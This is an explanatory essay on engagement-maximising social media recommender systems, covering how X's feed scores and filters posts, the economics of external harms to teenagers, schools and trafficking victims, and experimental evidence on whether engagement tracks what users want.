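# Engagement-maximising recommender systems and their social costs: adolescent mental health, trafficking and the problem of control

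## How a feed chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that chooses which items or accounts to show each user from a large pool. Social media companies use these systems to fill the feed, the stream of posts or videos that a user scrolls through. Most of the large companies order the feed by predicted engagement, where engagement means the clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time and return visits that their servers record. The older alternative, the reverse-chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Platforms have moved away from it. The eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper by Australia's online safety regulator, describes feeds that now hold more recommended material and less from friends and followed accounts.

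Critics argue that ranking posts by engagement causes harms that the ranking objective doesn't account for, especially to adolescents' mental health and to people whom criminals find through recommendations. This argument involves three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Social media use might be harmful regardless of how posts are ordered. Ranking might cause harm that a reverse-chronological feed would avoid. Or the problem might be ranking for engagement in particular, in which case ranking by another standard would do less harm.

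### Gathering candidates

A single app runs many recommender systems. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and former industry staff, mentions separate systems for the main feed, advertisements, comments, notifications and suggested accounts. The typical system works in stages. The platform removes items that break its rules, narrows the remaining pool to a set of plausible candidates, scores each candidate, then rearranges the results to serve secondary aims such as variety. Because the pool can contain billions of items, the narrowing stage has to use little computation per item.

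X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind "For You", its default feed, which makes it an unusually detailed public example. X (2026) explains in its notes to the code that candidate posts come mainly from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and a search across everyone else's posts. The search uses a "two-tower" model, which has two neural networks. One turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. The system then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

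The idea is older than neural networks. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, trace it to matrix factorisation, a method that became dominant during a public contest to predict Netflix users' film ratings between 2006 and 2010. Each user u gets a vector p and each item i a vector q, typically of 20 to 100 numbers, and the predicted match is their inner product:

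s(u, i) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

In an invented example with only two numbers each, a user is at (0.8, −0.2) and a film is at (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, a good match. A film at (−0.5, 0.8) scores −0.56, a poor one. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce past behaviour, and nobody assigns them meanings, though one may happen to match something recognisable, such as where a film falls between comedy and drama.

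*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned analysis of a later version of X's code, reports that for one request the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35.

### The score

For every candidate, a larger model estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of a range of actions. The list that X published in May 2026 has fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the later version, including some that are quantities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend on the post. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

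score(u, i) = Σ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here a runs over the possible actions, P(a | u, i) is the estimated probability that user u takes action a on item i, and wₐ is the weight on that action. The model learns the probabilities from records of what users did with earlier posts. People at the company choose the weights. The ranking system is engagement-based because nearly all the actions in the sum are forms of engagement.

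Twitter published a set of weights in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major social media platform had released its formula before. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, −74 for negative feedback (such as tapping "not interested") and −369 for a report. The table applies three of these weights to two posts, using invented probabilities.

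| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of negative feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0 | 0.235 |
| Post B | 5% | 4% | 0 | 0.565 |
| Post B, with some risk of annoyance | 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.195 |

Post A scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from likes and 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.135 from replies, a total of 0.235. Post B scores only 0.025 from likes but 0.54 from replies, a total of 0.565, so it ranks higher even though the user is four times as likely to like post A. A 0.5% chance of negative feedback on post B lowers its score by 0.37 to 0.195, which puts post A first. The order changes when that chance passes about 0.45%, or one viewing in 224. The order of a feed can therefore depend on small differences between the estimated probabilities of rare events, which are hard to estimate well.

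The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that one viewer will take the corresponding action. It never counts the likes or replies that a post has already received, but readers of the code often misunderstand this. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the 2023 release, lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and wrongly concludes that one such reply equals 150 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rebuts a similar claim about the 2026 weights, that one report cancels 468 likes, and adds that rare actions need large weights to affect the total at all. If a typical viewer has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of reporting a post, a weight of −234 subtracts 0.023 from the total, about as much as a 5% chance of a like adds.

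The weights also change over time. Narayanan pointed out that Twitter stored them apart from the code because its engineers adjusted them so often, and that the file had already changed once soon after its release. That probably explains why *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives a reply the weight of 27 reposts, twice the figure in the later list. Facebook's much-debated overhaul of its feed in 2018 was also a change of weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from late 2026 by the analyst Peter Mick, tracks X's weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August through −47.52, −52.272 and −53.07 to −55.72. The first two changes each made the weight exactly 10% larger in magnitude, which suggests that engineers adjusted it deliberately, though the numbers alone are not enough to establish why.

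In 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirms that the ranking once favoured replies but says it no longer does. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the basic reply weight has fallen from 13.5 in 2023, when it was 27 times the weight on a like, to 5, which is still ten times the weight on a like. For original posts where the user and the poster follow each other, a bonus raises the reply weight to 20, or forty times the weight on a like.

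### Filters, adjustments and display

Filters run before and after scoring. At X, the early filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or with words the user has muted. A later check removes spam, gore and deleted posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that this later check is stricter for recommended posts, because following an author switches off 26 of its rules. X can therefore show a post to the author's followers but withhold it from other users.

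Between these filters, X adjusts the scores. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author. When one author has several posts among the candidates, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. The system can also lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, so that new accounts have some chance of an audience.

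These steps matter because X's ranking model scores each candidate without reference to the others. This lets X save the scores and reuse them when a user refreshes within three minutes. But a post about dieting gets the same score whether it would be the only such post in the feed or the tenth. Any limit on repetition has to come from the later adjustments, and X has a selection step that penalises candidates for resembling each other. The company also chooses how strong this penalty is, and the current setting is 0.65 on a scale where 1 would ignore variety altogether.

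### The retraining loop

A user's response to one feed changes later feeds in two ways. The quicker one requires no change to the model. X's system, for example, takes the user's recent engagement as an input, so a few minutes spent on videos about running can soon bring more of them. The slower one occurs when engineers retrain the model on the accumulated records of all users, which changes its predictions for everybody.

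As De Pasquale and colleagues explain in detail, those records capture users' responses only to what the system has shown them. A user who has never clicked on a gardening video may be uninterested or may never have been offered one, and the data look the same in both cases. Position also distorts the data, because items at the top of the feed attract more attention whatever their merit. Training on such records can therefore produce a model that treats the effects of the system's earlier choices as evidence of people's tastes. An item that did well early gets a higher predicted score, which brings it more exposure and so more engagement in the next round of training data. Creators watch which formats succeed and make more of them, so the pool of candidates changes too.

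The feedback loop limits how much anyone can learn from the code about why a feed behaves as it does. Narayanan argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. He gives the example of Twitter, which in 2023 multiplied paying subscribers' scores by between two and four. The resulting gain in their audience, which only Twitter could have measured, could have been smaller or larger than that, because it depended on how users responded and how the system responded to them.

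### What learned models change

X says in the notes to its 2026 code that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that an engineer has chosen as relevant, such as the number of followers an author has. X instead uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, which is adapted from its Grok chatbot and makes predictions from the sequence of a user's past actions. The weights, multipliers and filters described above are also part of this newer system, and all of them are explicit settings, so the company still decides how much the predictions count.

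The change does remove some handles. In a system built from hand-picked inputs, an engineer who suspects that one of them is causing trouble can delete it and see what happens. A transformer that reads a history of actions contains no separate input for, say, interest in weight loss, and so there is nothing to delete. The engineer has to work around the model instead. Mick describes a recent case. X has a classifier that labels posts which fish for replies, and according to X's own description the ranking then leaves predicted replies out of a labelled post's score. The model that predicts the replies stays as it was. (Mick could not confirm that X had switched on the last piece of this arrangement.)

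Other designs make the weights harder to see. Moehring and colleagues describe systems in which the company first assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour, then trains a neural network to predict that value directly. The labels on the training data reflect the company's priorities, so changing those priorities means retraining the model. Large generative recommenders go further. In 2024, engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, proposed treating a person's actions as a sequence for a model to continue, much as a language model continues a text. In 2025, Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, introduced OneRec, a single model that generates the list of videos to show and replaces the separate stages of gathering and ranking. A regulator who asked for the weight on replies in such a system might find no such number in the software that serves the feed. It would be more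 useful to ask about the reward used in training and the system's measured behaviour.

Outside researchers have questioned how much they can check even with X's code. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, calls an earlier release "redacted" and worries that it gives a false impression of openness. X has since published more. Its May update included a small trained model that lets outsiders run the whole process but not reproduce the real feed. In August it added the code that affects a post's visibility and began testing a tool that shows some users the labels on their accounts and posts. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) expresses some caution about the August release, noting that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised regular updates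 to the 2023 code and that none came. Mick's record of changes through the autumn suggests that the company has kept the newer code more current.

### Recommending accounts

An account recommendation is a suggestion to follow, befriend or contact another user. Platforms use the same family of techniques to make these suggestions, but Moehring and colleagues note that they often do so with a separate system that may have a different objective. Such a system would naturally predict whether the user will follow the account or send a request, based on the network of existing connections, because two people with many contacts in common are likely to know each other. X places its "Who to follow" suggestions sixth in the feed.

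Recommending posts and recommending accounts differ more in their consequences than in their techniques. A suggested post takes up a few seconds, but a suggested account, once the user accepts it, keeps supplying posts. On X, those posts enter the candidate pool by the direct route, avoid the 0.75 multiplier if they are original, and are subject to 26 fewer visibility rules. On many platforms, a connection also makes it easier to send private messages. The suggestion also makes the suggested person easier to find, though they may have done nothing to invite it. An engagement score does not obviously account for that person's interests unless the company adds a prediction about them.

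### How companies decide what to launch

Engineers propose far more changes than a company can adopt, and companies usually choose among them with A/B tests. The company randomly assigns users to two groups, gives one the changed ranking and the other the existing one, and compares their behaviour over the following days or weeks. If the chosen metrics rise and the change breaches no guardrail (a limit on a measured harm), the company releases it to everyone.

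An A/B test is a randomised experiment, and such experiments also provide much of the best evidence about social media. Heavy users of a platform differ from light users in many ways, so a simple comparison of the two mixes the platform's effects with those differences. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so a later gap too large to be due to chance must come from the version each group was given. The effect an experiment measures depends on what it compares. Having some people stop using a platform tests the effect of use, giving some a reverse-chronological feed tests the effect of ranking, and giving some a feed ranked by another standard tests the effect of ranking by engagement in particular.

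Researchers often report results as effect sizes in standard deviations (SD) to compare studies that used different scales. The SD measures how widely a population is spread, and for many traits about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. Suppose that well-being scores on a ten-point scale have an SD of 2, and that the average is 6.2 in one group and 6.0 in the other. The effect size is 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The same effect size could come from a shift of 0.1 SD for everyone or a shift of 2 SD for only one person in twenty.

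Companies can detect much smaller effects than academics can because they can test on far more people. With n people in each of two groups, chance alone typically makes the group averages differ by about √(2/n) standard deviations (SD). That is 0.045 SD for a thousand people per group and 0.0014 SD for a million. So a platform can notice a tiny rise in time spent and adopt the change that caused it, while an outside study of a few thousand volunteers might miss an effect on mood thirty times as large.

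A/B tests capture only what the company measures, usually over a short period. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run continuous "holdout" experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for twelve months or more, because a change that raises clicks this month may leave people less satisfied over a year. Tests also miss effects that spread between users. If a new ranking rewards angry posts and creators respond by writing more of them, people in both groups see those posts, so comparing the groups shows little of the effect. If a company keeps only the changes that increase time spent, after several hundred tests its product will be shaped to increase time spent, even if none of its models has that target.

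How a company earns its money largely determines which metrics count. Most social media companies sell advertising, so they can show more advertisements when users spend more time in the feed. That time also produces more data for targeting them, which, as Moehring and colleagues observe, strengthens the incentive to pursue engagement. Product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, and investors favour companies that can deliver large audiences. According to Moehring and colleagues, TikTok's two key metrics are whether users come back and how long they stay.

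Advertisers' interests affect the feed more directly. After X ranks the posts, another program classifies them by whether advertisers would object to appearing beside them, and it can reorder the feed so that advertisements appear only next to suitable posts.

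## What makes a harm external to the platform

An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction brings to people outside it and that its price does not reflect. The standard account comes from the British economist Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Someone who provides a paid service may also help or harm people other than the customer, but cannot charge them for the help or be made to compensate them for the harm. Pigou's examples include factory smoke that raises a town's laundry costs and rabbits from a landowner's game preserve that overrun a neighbour's fields. Because providers consider only their own return, they do too much of what harms outsiders and too little of what helps them.

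Pigou did not count the losses of a producer's competitors as external harms, arguing that buyers gain as much from lower prices as the older producers lose. His example was town gasworks that faced competition from electric light. Similarly, a newspaper that loses advertising to Instagram suffers a real loss, but advertisers gain from the cheaper alternative.

It is less obvious who B is on a social media platform. Users give attention and data and receive a feed. Sperry (2024), in *A Law & Economics Approach to Social Media Regulation*, describes platforms as multi-sided markets in which advertisers subsidise users' access. On this view, users and advertisers are both parties to the transaction, and everyone else is an outsider. A literal reading of Pigou would count only advertisers, because only they pay money, and would make every harm to a user external. That is too broad to be useful,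 because it ignores what users exchange.

### Internalities, defects and crimes

An internality is a harm that people do to themselves by acting against their own best interest. *Regulating Internalities* (Allcott and Sunstein, 2015) defines it with a model in which a person acts when the benefit they perceive, d, exceeds the price, p. Their welfare depends on the true benefit, v, and the bias is b = v − d. Suppose that a user who scrolls for another half-hour loses sleep worth 3, and that the scrolling is truly worth 2 but feels worth 4 at the time. The user carries on because 4 exceeds 3, and ends up worse off by 1. The bias is −2, and a charge of 2 on the half-hour would cancel it, by the same algebra as a tax on smoke.

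The justification is different, however, because identifying an internality, unlike an externality, requires judging that someone chose badly. In an exchange of articles summarised in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015), Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley object that controlling consumers for their own good abandons any objective notion of the public good. Allcott and Sunstein accept a limit on such control. They would trust choices that are well informed, considered, active and far-sighted, and would set aside a choice only if it fails one of these tests and conflicts with choices that pass. If a user knows the facts, thinks them over and still wants to scroll until two in the morning, their framework gives a regulator no reason to interfere.

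A product defect is a fault that makes a product more dangerous than its buyer could reasonably expect. The usual victim is the customer, who can sue the maker. An externality needs no fault. A factory in perfect working order still produces smoke, and a feed that harms outsiders may be working as its engineers intended. The two can overlap. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, many US state attorneys general have sued platforms over algorithms they consider defective, and 42 states joined one suit against Meta. Whatever the legal theory, a harm is no longer wholly external if the company expects courts to make it pay.

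When a criminal uses a platform to find a victim, the platform's contribution is the harm that occurs with its recommendations minus the harm that would have occurred without them. If the criminal would have found the same victim anyway, the recommendation adds nothing. Any harm it does add is an externality of the recommendation, even though the criminal caused the harm, the law punishes the criminal for it, and nobody at the company intended it.

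### Four cases

When an adult scrolls for longer than they wanted, the harm is an internality because they chose the app, can delete it, and bear the tiredness themselves. A colleague may also have to cover for them, and that part of the harm is external. Experiments on self-control measure the internal part.

The harm to a 13-year-old who develops an eating disorder is harder to classify. In *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025), Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral researcher at Cornell, describes using Instagram during her own eating disorder. The app kept showing her exercise and recipe videos, even when she wanted entertainment. Each video was harmless alone, so moderators had no reason to remove it, and the harm came from the accumulation. Such harm to an adult user may be an internality, but harm to a child is one only if the child counts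 as a party to the transaction.

Harm to a child who uses the platform is arguably internal, because the child opens the account, enjoys much of what it offers, and supplies the attention that the platform sells. Sperry adds that parents and children can decide together how much to use an app, using existing controls. But courts in many countries will not hold children to most contracts, because children are poor judges of long-term harm, and a parent can judge for the child only if the parent can see the risk. Ranking makes the risk hard to see because each user gets a different feed, so a parent who tries the app learns little about what it shows their daughter.

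Pigou's strongest example of an uncharged harm also involves children. He thought that mothers who did factory work just before and after giving birth earned wages but gravely harmed their infants' health. Unlike those infants, a 13-year-old user takes part in the exchange. The most defensible view is therefore that the teenager has agreed to trade attention for entertainment but has not consented to the risk of illness. The family's treatment bills fall on people who may have agreed to nothing. Whether or not the illness itself is called external, the platform does not pay for it, and Mannix and Dudley's objection has little force against protecting a child. Firullo thinks that age is the wrong place to draw the line ("I'm 27 and I'm vulnerable"), and illness can undermine an adult's consent too.

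A school that hires counsellors because its pupils are distressed is clearly outside the platform. Pigou, borrowing from Bernard Shaw, wanted to charge the drinks trade for the extra police and prisons that drinking made necessary, and the school's spending on counsellors is a close parallel. Breathitt County, a rural school district in Kentucky, sought more than $60 million from the platforms for mental health programmes and lessons on digital dangers. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube slightly over $2 million. The total exceeds the district's $25 million annual budget. More than 1,300 other districts have filed similar suits, and the next trial is due in February 2027.

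These payments move a cost from a school back to the companies, but they do not show how much of it the companies caused. A former principal of the district's high school told Bloomberg that two assistant principals had spent at least half their time on social media problems, such as phones smuggled into class, filmed fights and online bullying. These problems come from social media use, and a reverse-chronological feed might not have prevented them.

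A trafficking victim who never used the platform is an outsider by any definition. Suppose an account recommendation introduces a trafficker to a recruiter, who then approaches the victim in person. The victim received nothing from the platform, accepted no terms and had no settings to adjust. Sperry, who generally expects users to be able to avoid harm most easily, makes an exception where platforms let people act under pseudonyms and nobody can trace them. Causation remains uncertain in such a case, since the trafficker might have found a recruiter by other means.

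### A worked example

Suppose a platform can choose between two ranking rules. Rule X earns the platform 10 and costs outsiders 1, while rule Y earns it 12 and costs outsiders 6. For simplicity, the earnings stand for everything the parties to the transaction gain.

| | Platform earns | Outsiders lose | Left for society | Platform keeps if it pays the outside cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
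| Rule Y | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The platform picks Y because 12 exceeds 10, although X leaves society better off by 3. Pigou's remedy is a charge equal to the outside cost, which leaves the platform with 9 under X and 6 under Y, so it switches to X. Charging only a fraction t of the outside cost would also work here if 10 − t exceeds 12 − 6t, which is true when t is above 0.4. A flat fee of 5 under either rule would not change the platform's choice, because 7 still exceeds 5. The charge has to vary with the harm, so somebody has to measure how much harm each rule does.

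Sperry's main objection starts from the economist Ronald Coase's point that either side may be able to prevent such a harm. Outsiders lose 5 more under Y than under X, while the platform gains only 2, so if bargaining were free they could pay the platform 3 to choose X and both would gain. But millions of scattered people cannot negotiate such a deal, and some do not know they are affected. Sperry concludes that the burden should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, and that this is usually the user or the parent. In the example, suppose parents and schools could cut Y's harm from 6 to 1 by spending 1 on precautions. Y would then leave society with 12 − 1 − 1 = 10, more than X does, and a charge of 6 would push the platform to X, the worse rule.

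Such easy precautions exist in some of the four cases but not others. An adult can set a time limit, while the trafficking victim can do nothing. Sperry, whose think tank gets some of its funding from companies, also warns that regulation can destroy benefits. Sperry cites a study of YouTube after a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission restricted targeted advertising on children's videos. It found that creators of those videos produced 13% less content and views of their channels fell by 22%.

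### The collective trap

The example assumes that people who use a platform gain from it. Economists usually infer this from their choice to use it, which is called revealed preference. This inference can fail even for people with perfect self-control, because they may prefer a world without the platform but still prefer using it to being the only one who leaves. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested for this among US college students.

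Students in the experiment put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under three conditions. They first priced quitting alone. They then priced quitting assuming the researchers would ask all other participants at their university to quit in exchange for payment. Last, they said what they would pay, or would need to receive, for every participant including themselves to quit. To encourage honest answers, the researchers would later draw a payment at random and make the offer only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated could miss out on a deal they wanted. According to the 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, the mass deactivation would go ahead at any university where two-thirds of students signed up.

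The table gives the average values for current users, taken from Bursztyn and colleagues' policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026). A negative figure means that users would pay to be rid of the platform.

| Value of four weeks' access, compared with | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Quitting when the researchers ask others to quit too | $39 | $37 |
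| Everyone on campus quitting | −$24 | −$6 |

The cost of being left out keeps people on the platform. If the average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if no one on campus used TikTok, and would lose another $55 by leaving alone, then that cost is about $79. For Instagram it is about $53. These figures are approximate, since people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to obtain it. Each student does better by staying while the others stay, even though students would be better off on average if they all left together. Students who used a platform they wished did not exist most often gave fear of missing out as a reason, with 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioning it.

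The trap is a true externality even though it harms users, because the harm of being left out comes from other people's transactions with TikTok, to which the user is not a party. It also harms people who have never joined. Among students without an account, 83% would pay something for a campus-wide break from TikTok and 56% for one from Instagram.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. By the paid measure, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% placed a negative value on the platform and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. Fewer than half of the Instagram users in the 2023 draft agreed to take part, and 39% of those who refused preferred a world without Instagram, so the experiment probably attracted people who liked it less than average. Only 5% of respondents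 wanted to live without map apps, which supports the method. All the participants were adults. Members of the research team have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media.

The experiment tested the effect of a platform's existence and did not vary its ranking. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest the two are linked, because a company can raise demand by making it worse to stay away. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and notifications or feeds could favour posts that people would hate to miss. A tax on use would have mixed effects here, because each person who leaves makes the platform less valuable to remaining users but eases the pressure on non-users.

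### Competition

A platform that reduces harm to outsiders may lose users to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two platforms both use rule Y and earn 12 each. If one switches to X, it gives up 2 directly and perhaps another 3 as users move to the rival's more engaging feed. Outsiders gain less than the earlier table implies, because the users who moved are still on Y. Both companies might accept a rule that bound them equally. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that parts of Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general depend on what its rivals do.

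Cooper and Arnao, writing in the magazine *ProMarket*, blame too little competition, which they say lets a few dominant platforms maximise engagement without much concern for users' experience. The two views concern different harms. Competition can push a company to fix things that users notice and dislike, because those users can leave. It doesn't give that power to schools or trafficking victims, who were never customers. More competition wouldn't necessarily end the collective trap either. Bursztyn and colleagues see no obvious reason why more platforms would help.

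### The argument in five premises

The case against engagement-based ranking can now be set out as five premises, each with the main objection to it.

1. Feeds maximise predicted engagement. The objection is that the score is only one part of the system, and that companies also apply filters, variety rules and penalties for content that users report.
2. Engagement departs from users' good. Firullo, who calls engagement a bad proxy for happiness, also supplies the reply: satisfied users come back, so a company that wants lasting profits has reason to keep them happy.
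3. Ranking changes what people see or whom they meet. Critics of this premise answer that people seek out what already interests them, and would find much the same posts and accounts in any feed.
4. Those changes cause harm. Unhappy teenagers may use social media more and look for darker material, in which case the harm came before the exposure.
5. The platform does not bear the cost. Lawsuits, departing users and nervous advertisers already return some of it, and parents or schools might be able to prevent the rest more cheaply.

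Not every claim of harm depends on all five premises. The claim about teenagers' own well-being depends on the second, but the trafficking claim does not, because an account recommendation could please both of the people it connects and still injure a third. Blaming engagement-based ranking in particular also requires comparing it with ranking by some other standard.

Even if all five premises hold, they establish only a gross cost. Pigou gave as much attention to benefits that nobody can charge for as to costs, and his examples include a lamp at a private door that also lights the street. A feed may spread a missing-person appeal to someone who recognises the face, or lead a sick teenager to a support group and so spare the school counsellor some work. If rule Y in the worked example also brought outsiders benefits worth 4, its net outside cost would fall to 2, and the net benefit to society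 would be 10 under Y, compared with 9 under X.

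## Whether engagement measures what users want

Companies rank by engagement partly because they have so much data on it. Servers record every click and every second of viewing at almost no cost, but companies have to ask users whether they were glad they spent that time. Treating behaviour as a sign of preference is sensible if people mostly do what they want. The claim that feeds harm their own users assumes that people often act against their own preferences, in ways that ordinary A/B tests would miss.

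### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how engagement can fail to measure what users want, even at a company that only wants to please them. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the crisps away.

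In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side views a stream of items. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive side and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and that interest survives each item with probability q. Each item also takes up time that would be worth W to the user if spent on something else. They count only the reflective side's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

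A visit therefore has two phases. Interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user would like to leave, but views another p/(1 − p) items on average before the impulsive side lets go. Adding the two phases gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user foresees the net benefit of a visit and stays away if it is negative. The company sees only the number of items viewed. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 3 and W = 1.

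| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Hard to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Very hard to put down | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Holding the user's interest for longer doubles viewing from 5 items to 10 and doubles the benefit. Making the feed hard to put down also doubles viewing, but halves the benefit. An A/B test that recorded only viewing would score the two changes equally. In the last row, a visit would run to more than 16 items and leave the user worse off, so the user quits. Viewing rises steadily until p reaches about 0.91, then drops to zero. A company that maximised viewing would stop just short of that point, with the user viewing almost 15 items and gaining almost nothing.

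Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so suppose that v = 3 + p. The user's benefit then grows until p is about 0.55, when a visit lasts about 6 items, and shrinks afterwards. Viewing keeps growing until p is about 0.94, when a visit lasts nearly 20 items. Between these two points, more engagement leaves the user worse off.

Engagement can also be a poor measure of benefit when nobody is acting on impulse. A series of long instructional videos keeps people watching for longer than one short video that answers their question, but each minute is worth less to them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can fail to be the most beneficial only if it is harder to put down, or if it holds interest for longer while giving less value per item. If no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising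 engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

A company cannot tell from the length of visits whether its feed holds users' interest or is just hard to put down, but it could ask users how satisfied they were after each visit. As visits got longer, satisfaction would keep rising if the feed held their interest and would eventually fall if it was just hard to put down. The company could also insert reminders to take a break, which give users a chance to think about whether to stay. If many people leave at the reminder, they were probably staying out of impulse.

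### How much use people would rather avoid

The model does not determine how large the unwanted phase is. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate its size using a 2020 experiment. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app on their phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and 42% did not want to change it.

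One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

Another group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that part of social media use is habit.

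Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is higher than the 16% reduction from time limits, probably because participants underestimated their future use and so set loose limits. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

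These estimates come from adults with an average age of 34, studied at the start of the pandemic, before short videos dominated many feeds. The researchers also helped participants set their limits, and think the effect would have been smaller without that help. But the estimate rises when they reweight the sample to match the US population.

Allcott and colleagues put the average cost of the extra use at a modest $4.62 per person over three weeks, or less than 30 cents for each unwanted hour. Across all American users, that is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value people get from a single large platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Paying people to cut down improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 SD, mostly through better concentration, but had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. So people can overuse a product by their own standards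 and still be much better off having it.

The experiment also leaves open how much of the 48 minutes is due to ranking, because it did not vary anyone's feed.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

To find out whether engagement-based ranking picks posts that people want, researchers have to compare its choices with people's stated preferences, or what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted Twitter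 to show them posts like it.

The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the reverse-chronological feed in standard deviations.

| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also contained more partisan posts and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD each), and its posts left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents (−0.17 SD). Milli and colleagues repeated the analysis with a language model instead of readers judging the posts, and found a similar pattern.

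Overall, participants slightly preferred the posts in the ranked feed to those in the reverse-chronological feed, but they liked the ranked feed's political posts less. They therefore probably preferred its non-political posts, although a different mix of political and non-political posts could also explain part of the gap. So a ranking system that is useful for sport or hobbies may be worse than no ranking for politics.

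Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But readers said that the ranked posts made them angrier, sadder and more anxious, as well as a little happier (0.12 SD). An economist might trust the A/B tests over a survey, because people may tell researchers that they dislike angry politics when they actually enjoy it, but this explanation fits some of the survey results badly. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would reduce the three unpleasant emotions, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for retention and people return to what makes them feel good.

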